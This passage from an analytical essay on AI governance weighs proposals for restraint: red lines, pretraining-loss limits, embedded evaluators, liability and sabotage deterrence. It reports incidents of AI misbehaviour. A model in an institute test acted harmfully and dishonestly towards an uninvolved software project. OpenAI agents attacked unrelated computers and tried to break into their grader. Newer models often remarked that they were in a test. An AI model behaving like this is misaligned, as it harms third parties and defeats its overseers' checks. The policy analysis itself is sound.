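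Officials reacted just as quickly to a threat that had not yet caused damage. On 30 November Anthropic published a new method, found by its AI, that a future quantum computer could use against some of the mathematics behind the newest encryption. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the method did not break the new American encryption standards, and advised organisations to keep moving to them. On 3 December NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said it remained confident in them.

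In the same week, separate, unpublished discoveries about current encryption led American officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026).

The encryption case counts against the idea that people must witness a harm before they act. Nobody had seen such a harm, and the officials themselves thought the danger was limited. But they could say which systems might fail and what the owners should install instead. Each owner could also switch alone, and would be safer for it. Like the new cyber defences, this was protection rather than restraint, since nobody gave up anything they wanted to keep.

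The clearest case of restraint came from American voters. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

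These voters limited building to prevent harm to their own water and electricity supplies. They were also in an easy position to do so, because a town that turns down a data centre gives up some tax revenue and perhaps some jobs but doesn't become less safe when the next town accepts one. A government that turned down a new AI system might become less safe if another government adopted it. The votes could slow AI development, but companies can build elsewhere, and few of the complaints were about losing control of AI.

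An incident in July 2026 made the danger less abstract. During a test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully towards a real software project and its maintainer, neither of which was part of the test. The institute says no harm resulted. It published an investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, in October. Anthropic also published its own, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

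The episode led to study and disclosure, and Anthropic had released two newer versions of the model by November. When the institute repeated the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. But their output also included more statements that they were in a test, so their better behaviour is hard to interpret. Readers who already worried about losing control of AI would find the incident alarming, while others could point out that the testers had switched off some safeguards and that nobody was hurt.

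### Other reasons for weak restraint

Rivalry, profit, domestic politics and honest disagreement could each explain why governments and companies have made strong statements but weak commitments, though each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Main cause | What should happen if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Unclear danger | Restraint grows as the evidence improves, even if rivals change nothing |
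| Rivalry | Restraint grows once rivals accept limits that others can check, even without new evidence |
| Profit | Companies accept cheap limits and resist expensive ones, whatever their rivals do |
| Domestic politics | Policy changes when the government or public opinion does |
| Honest disagreement | People who believe in the danger hold back, and people who doubt it do not |

In February 2025 Macron hosted a summit that pushed AI risk aside, and in November 2026 he hosted one whose declaration lists loss of control among the dangers. France had the same president and much the same commercial interests both times, but AI had become far more capable and the evidence of danger had grown. This supports the idea that clearer danger changes what leaders say, but it hardly shows that it changes what they give up, because the second declaration required so little of its signers.

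Britain refused to sign the 2025 declaration but signed the 2026 one. By then it had a new prime minister, and the two declarations dealt with different subjects, so we can't tell whether politics or evidence changed its position. The American government signed neither, which could be explained equally well by rivalry with China, dislike of regulation or doubt about the danger.

Profit explains some of the companies' choices. Anthropic added biological safeguards when they were affordable, and changed its promises before it had to keep the more expensive ones. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period, so investors apparently did not mind a delay of that length. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a ninety-day wait would test investors' tolerance more.

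Anthropic's policy suggests a way to test whether competition keeps the company from delaying. The company has promised to delay if it holds a clear lead, but at present it decides for itself whether it does. If an outside reviewer found that Anthropic had a clear lead and the company went ahead anyway, competition could not be the reason. If it waited, that would be good evidence that competition had kept it from delaying before.

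Other companies' responses to Amodei's proposed law could help explain why they race. A company that races only because its competitors do should welcome a waiting period that applies to all of them. A company that lobbied against the law would probably want to protect its profits or doubt that the danger justified the delay. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies, and any company could give that as its objection.

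The same problem affects governments. Testing whether rivalry or unclear danger is the main obstacle to slowing down would require changing one and not the other, for instance by letting American and Chinese inspectors check each other's laboratories before the evidence gets any clearer. If both governments then slowed down, unclear danger would not have been the main obstacle. Nobody has tried this, and meanwhile the evidence, the rivalry and the money at stake are all growing together.

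## 2023 to 2026: proposals for restoring restraint

Some people want to make the danger from AI as easy to see as the danger from nuclear weapons. Others doubt that anyone can do this in time, and look for a consequence that leaders would fear whatever they believed about AI. Still others think rival governments could cooperate while still disagreeing about the danger.

### Showing people the harm

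A warning shot is a harmful but limited AI event that shows decision-makers in advance what a larger one could do. If it happened in public, leaders would also know that their rivals had seen it.

The best evidence that a warning shot can change a leader's mind comes from an incident that METR investigated in August 2026. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little damage. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers. By September 2026 he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group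 of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He could easily have dismissed the incident as a competitor's mistake, but he argued that every company should act as if it had happened to them. He also cited how fast AI had advanced since the summer, so we can't tell how much the incident influenced him. The incident showed that agents could go wrong, but not how capable they would have to be to cause a disaster. In the laboratory games, a warning halfway through helped most when it narrowed down the danger point. Nobody can choose how serious a warning incident will be. People may dismiss a minor one, and one too serious to dismiss may itself be the disaster.

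A developer can also demonstrate a danger on purpose. In spring 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found a flaw that programmers had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take full control of a machine. Anthropic gave the model to more than fifty large organisations so they could repair their systems.

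But a demonstration of danger can also be a demonstration of power. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Ferguson (2026) sees the Mythos disclosure as a threat to Anthropic's competitors and, more importantly, to China, which would have nothing similar for at least six months. He worries that China's leader, Xi Jinping, might respond by seizing control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips. This is speculation about Xi, but the American reaction is documented. In May President Trump postponed an order on government reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that". The order he signed on 2 June only asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review. Anthropic itself had argued in May for policies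 that would lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The atomic bomb had the same double effect. Hiroshima inspired the plans for international control, but within two weeks it also led Stalin to order a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Demonstrations of AI disobeying its operators may be safer than demonstrations of what it can do for them, because generals don't want weapons that ignore orders. But a rival could still conclude that its own engineers would be more careful.

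*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tries to make the danger vivid through a story. An American and a Chinese project race each other, and in one of the two endings people lose control of AI. Vice President Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it. Two months later his government published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in the title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing one, but readers who think their country is in a race may mainly conclude that it should go faster. Reagan similarly drew two lessons from *The Day After*. A scenario also needs dates, and if they slip, some readers will stop believing in the danger.

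Exercises could show officials how a series of reasonable steps can end in war, as McNamara showed his colleagues on 27 October 1962. But they can also teach the wrong lesson. In the cyber wargame, most teams that had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear systems wanted to use it. If the team that builds the most powerful AI wins the game, the players will learn to hurry. If that team loses control of its AI, a sceptical official can say that the designers decided the outcome in advance.

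### Agreeing where to stop

Red lines are agreed capabilities or behaviours at which developers must stop or take set measures. They would address threshold uncertainty, which caused most of the breakdown in cooperation in the laboratory games, by giving everyone a known stopping point even though the point where danger begins is unknown. They would still need a penalty for violations, as the ozone treaty had.

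Someone also has to be able to tell when a developer has reached the line. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that six AI companies backed in 2023, describes how some developers name intolerable capabilities in advance and then test for them. One kind of test compares how novices perform with and without access to the model, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory simulation of part of a biological attack.

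Tests like this can show that a model is able to do something, and roughly how much it helps particular people with a particular task. A failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since a more skilled user or better tools might succeed where the testers failed. There is also no way to turn a test score into a probability of disaster.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares inspecting nuclear missiles with assessing AI systems. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons coming from their warheads, and trained experts on either side could check the reading. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, find no comparable way to detect what harm an AI system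 will do. They doubt that the time is right for formal limits, and suggest that governments begin by telling each other more about their military AI research.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, object that red lines would fail even with better tests. They give the example of a pause that begins when a model shows a hazardous ability such as hacking. Armed forces want that ability, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a serious problem for agreements about misuse, but governments have given up things their armed forces wanted. In 1972 the superpowers gave up nearly all missile defences, and they could check on each other by satellite. The objection also matters less for loss of control, since no army benefits from an AI system it can't command.

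### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a red line that companies could measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The model gives each possible token a probability, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity. A model that always gives the right token a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2.

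Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on the company's own test data, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers commit to common limits, set with perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. One possible condition for crossing them is a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. Companies could adopt these limits without agreeing on what would happen if they crossed them.

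Restraint would have to be restored quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Lowering the loss from 0.70 to 0.68 would take OpenAI eleven months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

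Two companies can't directly compare their loss figures, either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the right next word a one in four chance. The first treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a one in two chance, so its loss is only 0.69 per token, although it predicts the word no better. Companies could avoid this by measuring the loss per word or per letter on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could put together a shared test fairly easily.

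Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The comparisons below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

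| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback Kaplan describes is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be highly capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach a model behaviour that nobody intended.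 Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

SALT I had a similar flaw, since it limited launchers but not warheads. Kaplan proposes also tracking what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit based on all of these would be harder to get around, but also harder to agree on and check.

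Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would go on finding better training methods during a pause and could use them all at once afterwards. Suppose a company is twelve months from a dangerous level of capability and stops for six. If it then advances twice as fast, it still reaches that level in month twelve, with less time to study the last few models before that point. If it advances one and a half times as fast, it arrives in month fourteen. Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal because companies could improve the rules later. Their condition is that an independent body decides who has kept to the limit, and Pachocki didn't name one.

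### Who checks, and what they can tell others

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as its employees, as bank supervisors do in some countries. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises and would report incidents. This would strengthen the link about shared knowledge, because a company can hardly be expected to wait for rivals whose conduct it can't see. Anthropic has committed to this step unilaterally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also publishes figures on how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power.

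METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic gives an idea of how this would work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so even a reader who saw everything might not have been convinced. AP (2026) reported the estimate, which most of its readers have to take on trust.

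Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry, particularly if guided by a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Their responses could mean rivals are ready to slow down together, or that they expect the rules to suit them.

A shared scientific panel could help with disagreements over the evidence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a forty-member panel for AI. A panel helped in the case of ozone, where DuPont decided to stop making CFCs within days of scientists on the panel confirming that the chemicals were destroying ozone. But that panel had measurements from inside the ozone hole. Until evidence settles the question of loss of control, a panel on AI would have to report that experts disagree about it, as the *International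 AI Safety Report* already does.

### Making the cost certain

Liability would restore leaders' expectation that they will suffer the consequences themselves. If the law makes a company pay for the harm its systems do, its managers have a reason to be careful even if they think a disaster is unlikely. If it also makes executives personally liable, they can't leave the losses to shareholders.

The evidence for this comes from other fields. At Asilomar in 1975, the lawyers' talk of lawsuits seems to have made the biologists more determined to agree on rules. Ferguson mentions Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that began certifying products in the 1890s and whose standards became nearly compulsory once insurers and building codes adopted them. He also quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who thinks industry rules work only if regulators, insurers or courts back them.

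Liability is weakest against the largest harms, and a disaster that killed most people would leave nobody to sue. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. A law could require insurance, which would make the company pay something in advance, but insurers would have to set premiums when nobody knows the odds, and they can run out of money too. Courts also need to establish who caused the harm, which is difficult if a stranger removed the system's safeguards and misused it. Liability would probably do most to prevent frauds, cyberattacks and accidents of moderate size.

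Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a much harsher penalty for governments. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power expects its rivals to sabotage any project that aims at AI dominance, and they describe a series of increasingly severe steps that rivals could take. They expect rivalry to make officials accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly considered any chance above three in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere too high.

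| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spying | Reading a developer's messages, breaking into its staff's phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, secretly spoiling its training |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or the power plant that supplies it |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or power plant with missiles |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening other things the rival values |

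The threat could work on a leader who doesn't believe in loss of control, because that leader can still picture a missile hitting a data centre. Suppose a project costs 20 and has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, so it gains 30 on average. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of wrecking it, it loses 10 on average. The rivals don't need to believe in loss of control either, because a leader who keeps control of a far more powerful AI also threatens them.

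However, a government that plans to sabotage a rival has to decide when the rival has gone too far, so it still faces the problem of an unknown danger point. It may also have very little time to decide. If AI made research ten times as fast, two and a half years of ordinary progress could happen in the three months spent confirming an intelligence report.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, but they recommend cyberattacks that look like ordinary faults in training. A government that blames its own engineers for a failed training run will start again, while one that knows its rival carries out such attacks may suspect sabotage whenever something breaks.

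Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AGI race. If governments think AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack before a rival gets it, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it that way. The nuclear record contains no close precedent for such an attack. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes but did not, and the Stuxnet sabotage was aimed at Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The crises between India and Pakistan since 2016 show how steps towards escalation can become easier to take.

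Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to make the arrangement safer, including building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to bury them, much as the 1972 treaty kept cities open to missiles. They also think the threat of sabotage could persuade governments to accept inspections, perhaps by AI programs that report only whether a site is obeying the rules. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, since a government that can inspect its rival's data centres has less reason to attack them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also allow for "carefully crafted deterrence measures" alongside cooperation.

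### Cooperating without agreeing on the danger

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the engineer Eric Drexler tries to make the prize look less certain, while the other proposals try to make the harm, or some substitute for it, more certain. Governments don't know which line of AI research will succeed, whether systems that work in tests will work in a war, or what their rivals have already stolen. In 2023, for instance, the United States discovered that Chinese hackers had been inside some of its critical infrastructure for years. If no government can be confident of winning, Drexler argues, each has a reason to prefer an arrangement that keeps everyone safe. He suggests that governments start with joint work that requires little of them, such as safety standards and ways to verify that a weapon obeys agreed limits without revealing how it works. Later, they could use AI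 to build mainly defensive weapons.

The Cold War partly supports Drexler's argument. Uncertainty about what would happen next made leaders more careful in a crisis, but uncertainty about the other side's forces led them to build more weapons, as with the imaginary missile gap. His argument is therefore stronger for restraint in using AI weapons or escalating than for restraint in building AI.

Drexler also warns that the uncertainty could end, and that a government sure it was losing might then take extreme risks. It might even set off a nuclear explosion high above the sea, which could destroy electronics for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. This is a problem for the plans to publish measurements. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, such openness can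 make a close race between bitter rivals more dangerous.

Ferguson wants the United States and China to negotiate a détente, a relaxation of tension like that of the 1970s, with limits on AI weapons and a joint effort to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading. He also wants a binding agreement that stops American companies from releasing ever more powerful models to the public. He accepts that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but thinks China needs to talk now because it is behind and fears an American attack. But the Soviet Union was further behind in 1946, when it rejected the Baruch Plan, and it went on to build its own bomb. China might also think an agreement would make its disadvantage permanent, and the American government would have to give up a lead it has promised to keep.

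His plan to stop powerful models from spreading has better precedents, because the superpowers found it easier to restrain other countries than themselves. But Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months, including developers who let anyone download their models, and a treaty cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Whether negotiation can work depends partly on what each side expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense for a government that is certain its opponent will race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also think a government's own behavior can affect its opponent's decision, a possibility Tan's model leaves out.

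### Rules at home

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that, as with nuclear weapons, governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. A government can pass a domestic law without its rivals' consent and can start with harms its voters already see. By regulating at home, it also learns how to inspect AI companies, which it would need to know before admitting foreign inspectors or sending its own abroad.

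*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei has suggested for an American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and wider measures to slow progress. Some of the agreements Amodei wants between competitors would also be legally difficult without government support, which a law would provide.

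Public opinion would probably allow restraint. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans, and almost 80 per cent of Trump voters, wanted more regulation of AI. But in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop the states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal AI regulator. The federal centre that tests AI models had a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson notes is less than some senior researchers earn.

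Domestic rules would work best where companies race each other for profit, because a law can restrain all the competitors it covers at once. They would do much less to reduce the fear of China, and American companies would use that fear to argue against the rules. Britain has already put international agreement ahead of its own AI law. If the American government also waits for its rivals, neither country will have much to offer in negotiations.
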